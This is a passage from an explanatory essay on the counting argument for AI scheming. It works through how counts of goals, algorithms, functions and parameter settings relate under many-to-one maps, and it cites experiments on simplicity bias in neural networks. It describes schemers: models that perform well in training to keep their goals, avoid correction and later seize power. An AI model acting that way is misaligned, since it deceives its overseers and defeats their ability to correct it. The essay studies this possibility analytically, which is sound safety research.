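# How counts change across many-to-one maps from parameters to functions to algorithms to goals

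## The counting argument for scheming and the four things it might count

A counting argument predicts the outcome of a process from the number of ways each outcome could occur. One such argument in AI safety concerns scheming, in which an AI system performs well in training to gain power later for its own goals. According to the argument, far more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out the argument premise by premise.

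Estimates of the probability of scheming vary widely. Carlsmith gave about a 25% chance that a somewhat better than human model would be scheming if it was trained with 2023 methods, pursued goals coherently and understood its own situation. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a range from very unlikely to plausible for the closely related idea of deceptive alignment. Much of the gap between the first two estimates comes from disagreement about the counting argument. Carlsmith thinks a fairly large portion of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of it, while Belrose and Pope think it has no force.

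### Networks, parameters and training

A neural network is a program that turns a list of input numbers, such as the pixel values of a screen, into a list of output numbers, such as scores for possible moves. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with one more number (the bias), applies a fixed non-linear rule to the sum and passes the result on. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and a parameter setting assigns a value to each of them. Carlsmith uses a figure of about a trillion parameters for GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

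Nobody chooses these values by hand. Training starts from random ones and adjusts them to reduce the training loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training data fall short of what its developers asked for. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the computer draws a small random batch of training examples, works out how the loss on that batch would change if each parameter rose slightly, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

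θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ is the parameter setting, L the loss on the batch, ∇L the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η a small step size. A large training run repeats this step perhaps more than a million times, by Carlsmith's informal estimate. In reinforcement learning the feedback is a reward for what the model does, and the updates make highly rewarded actions more likely. Carlsmith uses "reward" broadly, for whatever signal drives the updates.

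A network's good performance in training doesn't determine what it will do elsewhere. In an example from Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a network learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, then meets the same forms with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by form both fit the training data perfectly, but Hubinger reports that networks consistently learn to sort by colour. Whatever makes a learning process favour one solution over another, apart from the data, is called its inductive bias. The same kind of problem arises with schemers and non-schemers, since both can do well in training.

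### Schemers and the other model classes

Carlsmith considers only models (trained networks) that use some picture of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He separates whether training produces such models at all from which goals they would have. He also uses the term "episode", which is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to care about the consequences of its actions. Training does not penalise a model for ignoring everything that happens after the episode ends.

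Take a model whose developers reward it for collecting gold coins during an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could earn high reward here:

- A training saint wants gold coins on the episode, which is exactly what the developers reward.
- A misgeneralized non-training-gamer wants something else that happens to go with the coins. It might want round gold objects, if coins were the only round gold objects in training.
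- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the reward itself, and collects coins because coins bring reward.
- A schemer also aims at the reward, but only because it expects good performance now to bring power later, to itself or to other AIs. What it wants in the end might be as many paperclips as possible over all of time.

The reward seeker and the schemer are both "training-gamers", meaning they understand the training process and deliberately try to score well by its standards. Carlsmith calls this understanding situational awareness. A schemer also needs a goal that extends beyond the episode and a belief that high reward serves it.

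The most prominent explanation for why collecting coins would help a model that cares about paperclips is what Carlsmith calls goal-guarding. SGD changes a model that scores badly, and may change its goals in the process. By scoring well, the model may keep its goals more or less intact and get a chance to pursue them once its developers can no longer correct it.

Non-schemers are not automatically safe, since a reward seeker may also fake good intentions if faking earns reward. Carlsmith singles out schemers because they have the strongest motive to defeat tests of their goals and to undermine early human efforts at control.

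### The strict argument and the hazy one

What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument has two premises and two further steps:

1. To get high reward, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can get high reward with any of a very wide range of goals that extend beyond the episode.
3. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that get high reward.
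4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

The coin case makes the first premise easy to accept. Each of the three non-schemers must want coins, something that tracks coins very closely, or the reward that coins bring. A non-schemer that wanted staples would look for staples and score badly.

For the second premise, Carlsmith lists three goals: paperclips, staples and happiness, each over all time. A model with any of these goals would behave the same way in training, because it would reason that power would help, that high reward leads to power, and that coins lead to high reward. But the premise holds only if scheming is a good strategy for all these goals, and Carlsmith has doubts about that. Training might keep changing the model's goals however well it scores. Later power might also be too remote to justify the effort.

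The strict argument is that schemers outnumber all other models among those that get high reward. Because it counts only models that have already passed this one stage of selection, it is less crude than the well-known bad argument that nobody will ever build a car because almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. The car argument leaves out the fact that engineers select the arrangement.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth, from "more" to "more likely". It requires assuming either that SGD is about equally likely to arrive at any individual model in the pool, or that, because we don't know which models SGD favors, we should give each one the same probability. The second assumption relies on the principle of indifference, the main target of Belrose and Pope's criticism. Carlsmith does not endorse the strict argument, because the classes differ in ways that might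 affect which model SGD selects. He compares it to guessing where Bob went to dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob might like Mexican food better, the number of restaurants is a poor guide, though perhaps not a worthless one.

Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection can offset a lopsided count. Suppose, as he does for illustration, that there are 2^100 (about 10^30) schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of SGD can at least halve the set of goals still in play, 100 further steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run has far more than 100 steps. This works only if training selects against schemers. Carlsmith thinks it may, because a schemer has to put effort into reasoning about its long-term plans that a training saint can skip.

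Carlsmith gives most weight to the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, assuming again that scheming is a good strategy. He concludes that the possibility should get substantive weight unless there is some further account of why training would avoid schemers. The number of goals does not fix a probability here, but it does affect how much weight he gives a possibility. For example, a model might chase reward because it wanted its developers to get a raise, but he gives that possibility no comparable weight because so few goals fit that description.

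In a reply to Belrose and Pope, he made explicit the premise that he is unsure which goals SGD's inductive biases favour and has no strong reason to think they favour non-schemer goals. He grants that the argument is informal and says he would like to see someone break it into more principled parts. He adds that evidence about the biases themselves could quickly override it.

### More of what?

Both versions depend on there being many of something, but in the strict version the thing counted changes between steps. The two premises are about goals, the third step is about schemers, which are models, and the fourth is about SGD, which adjusts parameters. The conclusion only follows if having many goals implies having many parameter settings, and neither premise shows this. If far more parameter settings yield a coin-lover than a schemer of any kind, most networks would not be schemers even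 though most goals would belong to schemers.

Carlsmith notes in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems infinite, so it needs a measure (a way of assigning sizes to infinite sets) rather than a count. Parameter settings on a real computer, by contrast, are finite. If each of n parameters takes 16 bits, there are exactly 2^(16n) settings. To explain how selection can outweigh a count, he uses schemer-like goals in one example and parameter settings that do not make a working chatbot in another. Later writers have disagreed about whether the argument concerns parameter settings or input-output behaviour.

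There are at least four levels, or kinds of item, at which one could count. The coin-collecting model has something at each of them.

The model's parameter setting is the list of numbers that training produced. Changing one number in the last decimal place gives a different setting, even if the model makes the same move on every screen it could see.

A model's function is its full mapping from inputs to outputs, which here means the move it makes on every possible screen. This includes screens that never came up in training, where functions often differ. In an experiment that Hubinger describes, researchers trained an agent to fetch a gold coin that always lay at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to head right instead. "Go right" and "go to the coin" are two functions because they give the same moves on every training screen but different moves when the coin is elsewhere. Training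 with the coin in varied places distinguishes them, but it does not distinguish a saint from a schemer, because a schemer in training fetches the coin wherever it lies. The saint and the schemer differ, if at all, on inputs that offer the schemer a real chance of power.

The model's algorithm is the step-by-step procedure that gets it from screen to move. One procedure might locate the coin and compute a short path to it, while another searches an enormous stored list of cases. If the two produce the same move on every screen, they compute the same function. A schemer's procedure would also include recalling the model's long-term aim, working out that reward serves that aim, and checking whether to stop pretending yet. People disagree about how different two procedures must be to count as two algorithms.

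A model's goal is what it pursues, such as coins, round gold objects, reward or paperclips. Theorists usually write a goal as a reward or utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are. The argument for scheming relies on the fact that very different goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training.

Suppose there are only three models: a saint, a schemer whose goal is paperclips and a schemer whose goal is staples. If we count goals, schemers outnumber saints two to one. If we count behaviours in training, we may find only one, because all three models may act the same way. If we count functions, the answer depends on what the two schemers would do given an opportunity for power. They might seize it in the same way and act differently only once the factories are running, or they might act differently from the start. If we count algorithms, the schemers might share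 one procedure with a different goal filled in, and whether that is one algorithm or two depends on how finely we divide procedures. If we count parameter settings, the answer depends on how many settings produce each model, which the premises of the counting argument don't specify.

"There are more schemers" is therefore an incomplete claim until we specify what is being counted. Whether a majority at one level carries over to the next depends on how the levels are related, particularly on how many items at one level correspond to a single item at the other. Even if we knew this, we would still need to determine which of these counts, if any, bears on what training produces, and that is the question that matters for prediction.

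## How a count changes under a many-to-one map

Suppose a small town has 15 single adults and 10 married couples, and each single adult or couple forms one household. Most households then have a single adult (15 of 25), but most adults are married (20 of 35). Feld and Grofman, in *Puzzles and Paradoxes Involving Averages*, use this example to show how a majority can reverse when the unit of counting changes. They don't treat either figure as wrong. A sociologist studying marriage needs the share of adults, while an estate agent needs the share of households.

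The same arithmetic applies to a move from goals to algorithms, or from functions to parameter settings.

### The odds rule

A map assigns each item in one set exactly one item in another. Each adult in the town belongs to one household, so there is a map from adults (the finer level) to households (the coarser level). It is many-to-one because two adults can share a household. The preimage of a household is the set of adults who live there, and its multiplicity is the number of those adults, here 1 or 2. Preimages never overlap, and together they include every adult, so the multiplicities add up to the town's adult population.

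For neural networks, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) defines a "parameter-function map", which takes each parameter setting to the function it computes. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls the preimage of a function under this map its "neutral space", a term from genetics. The size of a preimage depends on how finely one distinguishes functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compares functions only by their outputs on a finite dataset. If that dataset contains only the training screens, "go right" and "go to the coin" count as the same function, and their preimages merge.

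Now take two classes, A and B, such as schemers and non-schemers. Suppose A has m_A items at the coarser level and B has m_B. Let k_A be the mean multiplicity of A's items, meaning the total number of finer items in A divided by m_A, and define k_B in the same way. The numbers of finer items are then

N_A = m_A × k_A and N_B = m_B × k_B

and dividing one by the other gives the odds rule:

N_A / N_B = (m_A / m_B) × (k_A / k_B)

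The odds at the finer level equal the odds at the coarser level times the ratio of the mean multiplicities. In the town, the odds of married to single are 10/15 for households. Multiplying by 2/1 gives 20/15 for adults.

The condition for a reversal follows directly. If A leads at the coarser level, B leads at the finer level exactly when

k_B / k_A > m_A / m_B

If class A has more outputs than class B under a many-to-one map, B has more inputs only if its mean multiplicity, the average number of inputs per output, exceeds A's by a larger factor than A's lead in outputs. For example, if there are 1.5 times as many single-person households as couple households, more people live in couple households, because each has two people instead of one. If the two factors are equal, the classes have the same number of inputs.

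The rule also shows that a long list of goals proves little by itself. Splitting "paperclips" into "steel paperclips" and "brass paperclips" adds a schemer goal but no new network. The number of goals rises, their mean multiplicity falls in proportion, and the number of parameter settings stays the same. Goals that no network of a given size could pursue have a multiplicity of zero, so adding a million of them to the list does not change the number of parameter settings either.

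### A worked example with four levels

The numbers in this example are invented. The example assumes that each parameter setting computes one function, each function corresponds to one algorithm, and each algorithm serves one goal. Real algorithms may not fit this pattern, because two different algorithms can compute the same function.

| Level | Items per item in the row above (schemer, non-schemer) | Schemer items | Non-schemer items | Non-schemer share |
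|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | – | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Algorithms | 2, 30 | 18 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Functions | 20, 4 | 360 | 120 | 25% |
| Parameter settings | 10, 90 | 3,600 | 10,800 | 75% |

The lead changes at every step. Schemers lead nine to one among goals, but the non-schemer goal has 15 times as many algorithms as each schemer goal, so non-schemers lead 30 to 18 among algorithms. Each schemer algorithm has five times as many functions as each non-schemer algorithm, which puts schemers ahead three to one among functions. Each non-schemer function has nine times as many parameter settings as each schemer function, so non-schemers lead three to one among parameter settings.

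The number of parameter settings per goal is the product of the multiplicities along the chain. Each schemer goal has 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 settings, and the non-schemer goal has 30 × 4 × 90 = 10,800, which is 27 times as many. Schemers have nine times as many goals, so non-schemers have 27 / 9 = 3 times as many settings overall, the same three-to-one result as before. Here, we need all three multiplicity ratios to tell which class has more settings.

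When multiplicities vary within a class, each mean must give equal weight to every item at its own level, so the mean number of functions per algorithm must weight all algorithms equally. Suppose a class has two goals. One has a single algorithm covering 100 functions, and the other has 99 algorithms covering one function each. The class then has 100 algorithms and 199 functions, or 1.99 functions per algorithm. Averaging the two goals' means would give 50.5 functions per algorithm, and multiplying that by 100 algorithms would give 5,050 functions instead of 199.

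The percentages in the table are shares of a count, and they are probabilities only if every item at the level being counted is equally probable. In *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, the physicist Giulio D'Agostini notes that people often forget the clause "if all the cases are equally probable" in the textbook definition of probability as favourable cases divided by all cases. Reading all four percentages as probabilities would therefore require a different equal-probability assumption for each row.

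Suppose instead that we assign equal probabilities only once, to the 14,400 parameter settings. Each function, algorithm and goal then gets the total probability of the parameter settings that map to it. This is called the induced distribution, or pushforward. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, uses the same idea when it describes how a distribution over parameters induces one over functions. In the example, each schemer goal gets 400/14,400, or about 2.8%, and the non-schemer goal gets 75%. The non-schemer share is also 75% at the other three levels. Carrying one distribution up the chain never produces a reversal, because the reversals in the table come from assigning new equal weights at each level.

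Working out a parameter setting's probability from its goal's probability takes extra information, because a goal's probability could be divided among its settings in many ways. If each of the ten goals gets 10% and we divide that equally among its settings, a schemer setting gets 1/4,000 and a non-schemer setting gets 1/108,000, so each schemer setting is 27 times as probable as each non-schemer setting. Someone who proposes equal weights on goals would need a reason to think training favours schemer settings that strongly.

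Equal weights at one level give equal weights at the next only if all the preimages are the same size. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) has an example with 2^1000 possible sequences of outcomes, which we can think of as 1,000 yes-or-no trials. If each sequence has the same probability, the distribution peaks sharply around an even split, because far more sequences have about 500 yeses than about 50. More than 99% of the probability falls on sequences with 45% to 55% yeses. If we instead give every possible share of yeses the same probability, that range gets only about 10%.

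### Why one large preimage can decide the result

The odds rule depends on the mean, which a few very large values can dominate, so comparing a typical schemer goal with a typical non-schemer goal can mislead. Cut the Knot's *The Size of a Class* describes a school with two classes of two students and one class of five. Five of the nine students are in the large class, even though most of the classes are small.

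In the four-level example, suppose eight schemer goals have 400 parameter settings each and the ninth has 11,000. The typical schemer goal still has only 1/27 as many settings as the non-schemer goal, but schemers now have 14,200 settings in total, more than the non-schemers' 10,800. Showing that most schemer goals are hard for a network to represent would not show that schemers are rare among parameter settings, because a single easy goal could have enough settings to make up for the rest.

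How strong this effect is depends on how uneven the preimages are. Feld and Grofman (1977), in *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox*, studied 737 classes at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. The mean class had 40.5 students, but the average student was in a class of 147. They derive the ratio between the two averages as

1 + (standard deviation / mean)²

where the standard deviation measures how widely class sizes vary. If all classes were the same size, the ratio would be 1. In the music department, which had 30 classes, it was 12. A ratio that high requires one class to have had roughly 40% or more of the department's enrolments.

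The same formula applies to parameter settings and functions. Functions picked at random from a list have the mean multiplicity on average, while functions found by picking parameter settings at random have a higher average multiplicity, by exactly this ratio. Sampling settings therefore turns up functions with large preimages much more often than picking from the list does.

Very uneven preimages are common in genetics, where many genotypes (genetic sequences) produce the same phenotype (the resulting trait or structure). A review, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), describes a few phenotypes with many genotypes each, while most phenotypes have only a few. In Schaper and Louis's simulations in *The arrival of the frequent* (2014), a mutation's chance of producing a given phenotype was roughly proportional to the share of all genotypes that have it. A phenotype with a large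 preimage could take over a population even when much fitter phenotypes with smaller preimages were potentially accessible. Researchers have to measure whether neural networks have similarly uneven preimages.

A reversal of this kind may also explain why an argument that Belrose and Pope present as absurd goes wrong. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that networks which merely fit their training data can do almost anything on other inputs, while networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect networks not to generalise, but in practice they often generalise well. This is possible if the functions that generalise have a much larger mean multiplicity than those that don't.

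### Volume in place of number

So far the number of parameter settings has been finite. Theorists usually treat each weight as a real number, so two functions may each have infinitely many settings. Counting then can't distinguish them, so theorists measure the volume of each function's set of settings instead.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It outputs "yes" for every input if a + b is less than 1/2, and "no" for every input otherwise. The possible settings form a square of area 1. The "yes" settings form a triangle in one corner with area 1/8, and the "no" settings fill the remaining 7/8. Both regions contain infinitely many points, so we compare their areas instead, which gives odds of seven to one in favor of "no". The odds rule still works if mean volume replaces mean multiplicity.

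With many parameters, small differences in width become enormous differences in volume. A minimum is a region of parameter space with low training loss, and it is flat if the loss rises slowly away from its centre. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that if one minimum is twice as flat as another in each of N directions, it has 2^N times the volume. A region only 10% wider in each of a million directions has 1.1^1,000,000 times the volume, a number with more than 41,000 digits. Fan and colleagues also point out that the number of minima matters, because many small ones can together take up more volume than a few large ones.

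Volumes are also hard to estimate. A common method measures the distance from a minimum to the edge of the region around it in random directions, raises each distance to the power N and averages the results. In high dimensions, the largest distance dominates the average. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, report that the basic estimator is correct on average but millions of orders of magnitude too small with high probability. They improve it by sampling more often in the flatter directions.

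The set of parameters that produce a single function can also have zero volume. If a network multiplies its input by one weight w, every value of w gives a different function, so each preimage is a single point with no length. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure a neighbourhood of networks whose behaviour stays within some tolerance c of a reference network. The choice of c can change which of two neighbourhoods is larger. As c shrinks, the volume around a minimum typically shrinks like a power of c, and the power differs between minima. Suppose, for illustration, that one region has volume c² and another has volume c/100. At c = 0.1 the first is ten times larger, but at c = 0.001 the second is.

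Volume also depends on the coordinates used to describe the parameters. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then x² has a 50% chance of being below 1/4, because this happens exactly when x is below 1/2. If x² were uniformly distributed instead, the chance would be 25%. A uniform distribution over x is therefore not uniform over x², because squaring shrinks some intervals and stretches others. It maps the interval from 0 to 0.1 to one of length 0.01, and the interval from 0.9 to 1 to one of length 0.19.

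The same thing happens with a network's weights. In *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) start with a bell-shaped distribution for a weight θ, whose probability density (probability per unit of length) is highest at zero. When they describe the same model in terms of 1/θ, the density is highest where θ is about 1.4 or −1.4. When they fitted a simple model both ways, the second description produced a less smooth function. They also show that a suitable change of coordinates can give any chosen parameter setting the highest density, whatever the data.

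Changing coordinates changes which distribution counts as "equal weight" and where the density peaks, but a region keeps the same probability if one converts the distribution correctly. Even without a change of coordinates, the most probable setting may not compute the most probable function. Suppose four settings have probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. If the first computes one function and the other three compute another, the first function has a probability of 30% and the second 70%. Qiu and colleagues find a continuous version of this mismatch in their models.

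Counting the settings that a computer can store still requires choosing a measure. Standard 16-bit floating-point numbers are denser near zero, with about half of the positive values below 1, so weighting every stored value equally is different from weighting every unit of length equally.

Ordinary volume can also be infinite. Fan and colleagues note that multiplying one layer's weights by a number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the network the same, however large the number. Scherlis and Belrose found infinite volumes in practice, partly because some pixels in their digit images were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value. They instead measure each region by its probability under the initialisation distribution, which is the chance that a network's random starting weights fall inside it. The total is then 1.

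Developers draw weights from that distribution, which is a practical reason to prefer one measure. Qiu and colleagues also question how much the dependence on coordinates matters in practice, because developers don't change coordinates during training and have designed their methods around the standard ones. Neither point shows that trained networks end up in regions in proportion to their size. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) finds that volume matters more as the amount of training data grows.

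### When an item belongs to more than one preimage

The odds rule requires each finer item to correspond to exactly one coarser item. If the same algorithm could serve a schemer goal or a non-schemer goal, the relation between algorithms and goals is many-to-many, and the preimages of the two goals overlap.

Suppose there are ten equally probable algorithms. Two fit only schemer goals, two fit only non-schemer goals and six fit either. Eight algorithms are then compatible with scheming and eight with not scheming, which makes 16 in total even though there are only ten algorithms. To find the probability of each kind of goal, we also need to know how likely each is given the algorithm:

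P(goal) = sum over algorithms of P(algorithm) × P(goal given algorithm)

A model has exactly one of the ten algorithms, so the probability that it has a given goal is the sum, over all ten, of the algorithm's probability times the probability of the goal given that algorithm. In a many-to-one map, every conditional probability is 0 or 1, so this sum is the total probability of the algorithms that map to the goal (the goal's preimage).

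In the example, let w be the probability that a model with one of the six ambiguous algorithms has a schemer goal. The probability of a schemer is then 0.2 + 0.6w, from 20% to 80%. Counting algorithms gives no information about w. Setting w to 1/2 gives 50%, but that is another use of the principle of indifference and must be justified separately.

If the relation between functions and algorithms is also many-to-many, the formula needs a second set of conditional probabilities:

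P(goal) = sum over functions and algorithms of P(function) × P(algorithm given function) × P(goal given algorithm)

This version assumes that once we know the algorithm, knowing the function gives no further information about the goal. That would be false if, for example, two models used the same general planning procedure with different goals and acted differently when offered power. The last term would then have to be the probability of the goal given both the algorithm and the function.

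## From parameters to functions

Each parameter setting gives a network one function, but many settings can give the same function. Some of these settings are related by symmetries, which are ways of rearranging a network's weights that leave every output unchanged. Symmetries multiply the number of settings per function by a huge factor, but the factor is the same for most functions, so it rarely affects which class of functions has more settings. The number of settings differs more between functions when some need only part of the network, because the unused weights can then take many values.

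### Counting the settings of a two-unit network

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + a₂ tanh(b₂x + c₂) + d

In each hidden unit, b is the incoming weight, c the bias and a the outgoing weight, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. With the output's own bias d, that makes seven parameters. One function this network can compute is

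f(x) = 3 tanh(x + 1) + 2 tanh(2x − 1)

Swapping the two units, along with all their weights, only changes the order of the sum. Reversing the signs of all three of a unit's numbers also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example, −3 tanh(−x − 1) equals 3 tanh(x + 1). With two orders and two signs for each of the two units, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings compute this function.

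As Farrugia-Roberts (2023) recounts in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Sussmann proved in 1992 that exchanges and sign changes are the only ways to change the parameters of a network of this kind without changing its function, provided that neither unit is redundant. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) treats the same kind of network with any number of inputs, outputs and hidden units. If the network has n hidden units and none is redundant, 2^n × n! parameter settings give the same function, where n! is the number of ways to order n units. For 40 hidden units this is about 9 × 10^59.

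Many modern networks instead use ReLU units, which output their input sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Fan and colleagues point out that scaling weights up in one layer and down in the next can leave the function unchanged. This rescaling can be done separately for each ReLU unit, so a continuous family of parameter settings computes each function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that exchanging units preserves the function for any type of unit, but this rescaling does not preserve it for tanh units.

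In the two-unit tanh network, each function that needs both units has eight parameter settings, so counting settings doesn't favour one of these functions over another. By the odds rule, if one class contains more of these functions than another, it also has more settings.

The function 3 tanh(x + 1) needs only one of the two units. The spare unit can have an outgoing weight of 0, with any incoming weight and bias. It can have an incoming weight of 0, which makes its output a constant that d can cancel. It can also duplicate the working unit, with outgoing weights that sum to 3, such as 10 and −7, or duplicate it with the signs reversed. Farrugia-Roberts proves that all the settings of such a function form one connected set. One can move between any two of them along straight segments without changing the function, whereas the eight settings of the two-unit function are isolated points.

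Suppose we store each parameter in 16 bits and ignore rounding in the network's arithmetic. Then at least 2^32 parameter settings, or about 4 billion, produce 3 tanh(x + 1), because the spare unit's incoming weight and bias can take any value. The function that needs both units has 8 settings. A constant function needs neither unit, so at least 2^64 settings, or about 2 × 10^19, produce it.

With real-valued parameters, the settings that have a redundant unit take up no volume, just as a line has no area. A random draw therefore never hits one exactly. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that these settings may still matter, because training does not pick settings at random. Random draws do hit settings in which some unit barely affects the output. Whether those settings compute the same function as a smaller network depends on how finely we distinguish outputs.

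### The probability that random weights compute a function

Researchers often avoid that difficulty by studying Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. There are then finitely many functions, and each can have a region of parameter space with real volume. The size of the region is P(f), the probability that a network computes the function f when its weights are drawn from the initialisation distribution:

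P(f) = ∫ 1[network with parameters θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the density of the initialisation distribution, and the bracket equals 1 if the network computes f and 0 if it doesn't. The integral is the probability of f's preimage, so P(f) is an induced distribution over functions.

A network with two inputs and no hidden units is small enough to solve by hand. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose we draw both weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero.

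| Weights | Outputs for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | P(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive and larger in size, w₂ negative | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive and smaller in size, w₂ negative | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive and larger in size, w₁ negative | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive and smaller in size, w₁ negative | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1/8 |

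This network can compute six of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, and two of those six are twice as probable as the other four.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves a result about such networks with any number n of inputs. Let t be the number of input combinations that get the output 1. Every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n). The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. The 2^n ways to assign signs are equally probable, and each gives a different value of t.

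With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128. Seven functions output 1 for exactly one input combination, and their combined probability is also 1/128. Far more functions output 1 for about half of the combinations, but those with any one value of t still have a combined probability of 1/128. So an individual function is more probable on average if its outputs are lopsided, because fewer functions share its value of t.

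A year earlier, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis had estimated P(f) for a network that can compute almost any Boolean function of seven inputs (*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, 2018). Seven inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) of them. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The researchers drew its weights up to 10^10 times, recorded the string each time and counted the repeats.

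Some functions appeared many times and others only once. Their probabilities roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most probable function is a tenth as probable as the first. If the law holds for all 2^128 functions, P(f) spans about 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, since 10^10 draws can only reveal about 10 orders of magnitude.

The frequent functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared their results with an upper bound from earlier work on input-output maps in general:

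P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) stands for the complexity of f. In theory this is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string. No algorithm can compute that length for every string, so the researchers used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads through the string. A string of 128 zeros scores low and a string of coin flips scores high. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, raising K by 10 lowers the bound by a factor of 1,024.

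The bound sets only an upper limit on a function's probability. It prevents complex functions from being probable, but it would also hold if every simple function were rare. The 2019 paper lists further limits. The rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. The bound also shows only that any strong bias will favour simple functions, not why a network is biased. The theorem about t partly fills this gap by proving that one very small network is biased.

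### Weakening the bias

A correlation between simplicity and probability could be a side effect of something else that makes networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by changing the strength of the simplicity bias while keeping the architecture the same. They again used Boolean functions of seven inputs, but with a tanh network with 10 layers of 40 units, and estimated P(f) from 10^8 random draws of the weights.

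They varied the standard deviation of the initial weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8. Large initial weights put a deep tanh network into a chaotic regime, in which a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until the outputs are almost unrelated. Functions this erratic tend to be complex, and the bias towards simple functions weakened as σ_w rose in tanh networks but barely changed in networks with ReLU units.

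Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39), so each of the simplest functions had a probability of only about 3 × 10^(−14). Each complex function is much less probable, but there are so many of them that the network almost always computes one.

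The odds rule explains why a modest change in the bias matters so much. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution like this at σ_w = 1. If P(f) instead falls as 2^(−0.8K), a function with K = 50 is about 10^12 times as probable as one with K = 100. But there are about 10^15 times as many functions with K = 100, so as a class they are about 1,000 times as probable as those with K = 50.

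This affected how well networks generalised after training. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one uniformly at random did no better than chance on the test half. When the target function was simple, networks that started at σ_w = 1 did much better than chance, and those that started at σ_w = 8 did significantly worse than those that started at σ_w = 1. Both did badly on very complex targets. The section "Experiments that compare random weights with trained ones" covers the separate question of whether training selects functions in proportion to P(f).

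The main weakness of this evidence is how small the problem is. In the *Peer Review File* for the 2025 paper, one referee called the seven-input setup "extremely unrealistic" and rejected the paper, while two others recommended publication. Mingard and colleagues replied that the network can compute all 2^128 functions and can easily overfit, so the question of why it generalises already arises at this size. They also found that raising σ_w hurt generalisation on two standard image datasets, although those problems were too large for a full calculation. This is decent evidence that multiplicities can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, but much weaker evidence about large language models. Mingard and colleagues themselves suggest that much of the recent progress in those models comes from biases introduced by the training algorithm.

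### The overfitting parody

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope apply their parody of the counting argument to an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), in which a network learned to add two four-digit numbers. The parody implies that the network should overfit, getting its training problems right and new ones wrong.

Each number can take 10,000 values, which gives 100,000,000 possible problems. The answer can be any of 19,999 sums. A function assigns one sum to every problem, correctly or not, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions. The training set had 992 problems. A function that gets all of them right is still free to give any answer to the other 99,999,008, which leaves

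19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 10^430,096,561

functions that fit the training data perfectly.

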